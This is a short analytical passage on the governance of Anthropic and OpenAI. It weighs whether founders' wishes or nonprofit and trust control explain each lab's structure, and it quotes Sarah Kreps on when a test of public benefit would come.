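The founders' wishes explain what happened at Anthropic better than what happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders designed its trust and have mostly seemed to want the same things as the trustees. OpenAI's leaders tried to end the nonprofit's control, and two state attorneys general stopped them, so the founders' wishes cannot explain why that control survived. Financial and competitive pressures cannot explain it either, since they also favored ending that control. But it is much less clear that the nonprofit's control has ever kept a model from the public when OpenAI's executives wanted to release it.

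Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". At Anthropic, a real test would also require the trustees and the founders to disagree. The founders' special share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven belong to the group that holds it. Until then, a cautious decision by Anthropic's board could come from either the trust or the founders, and only an open dispute over a release would show which had the final say.
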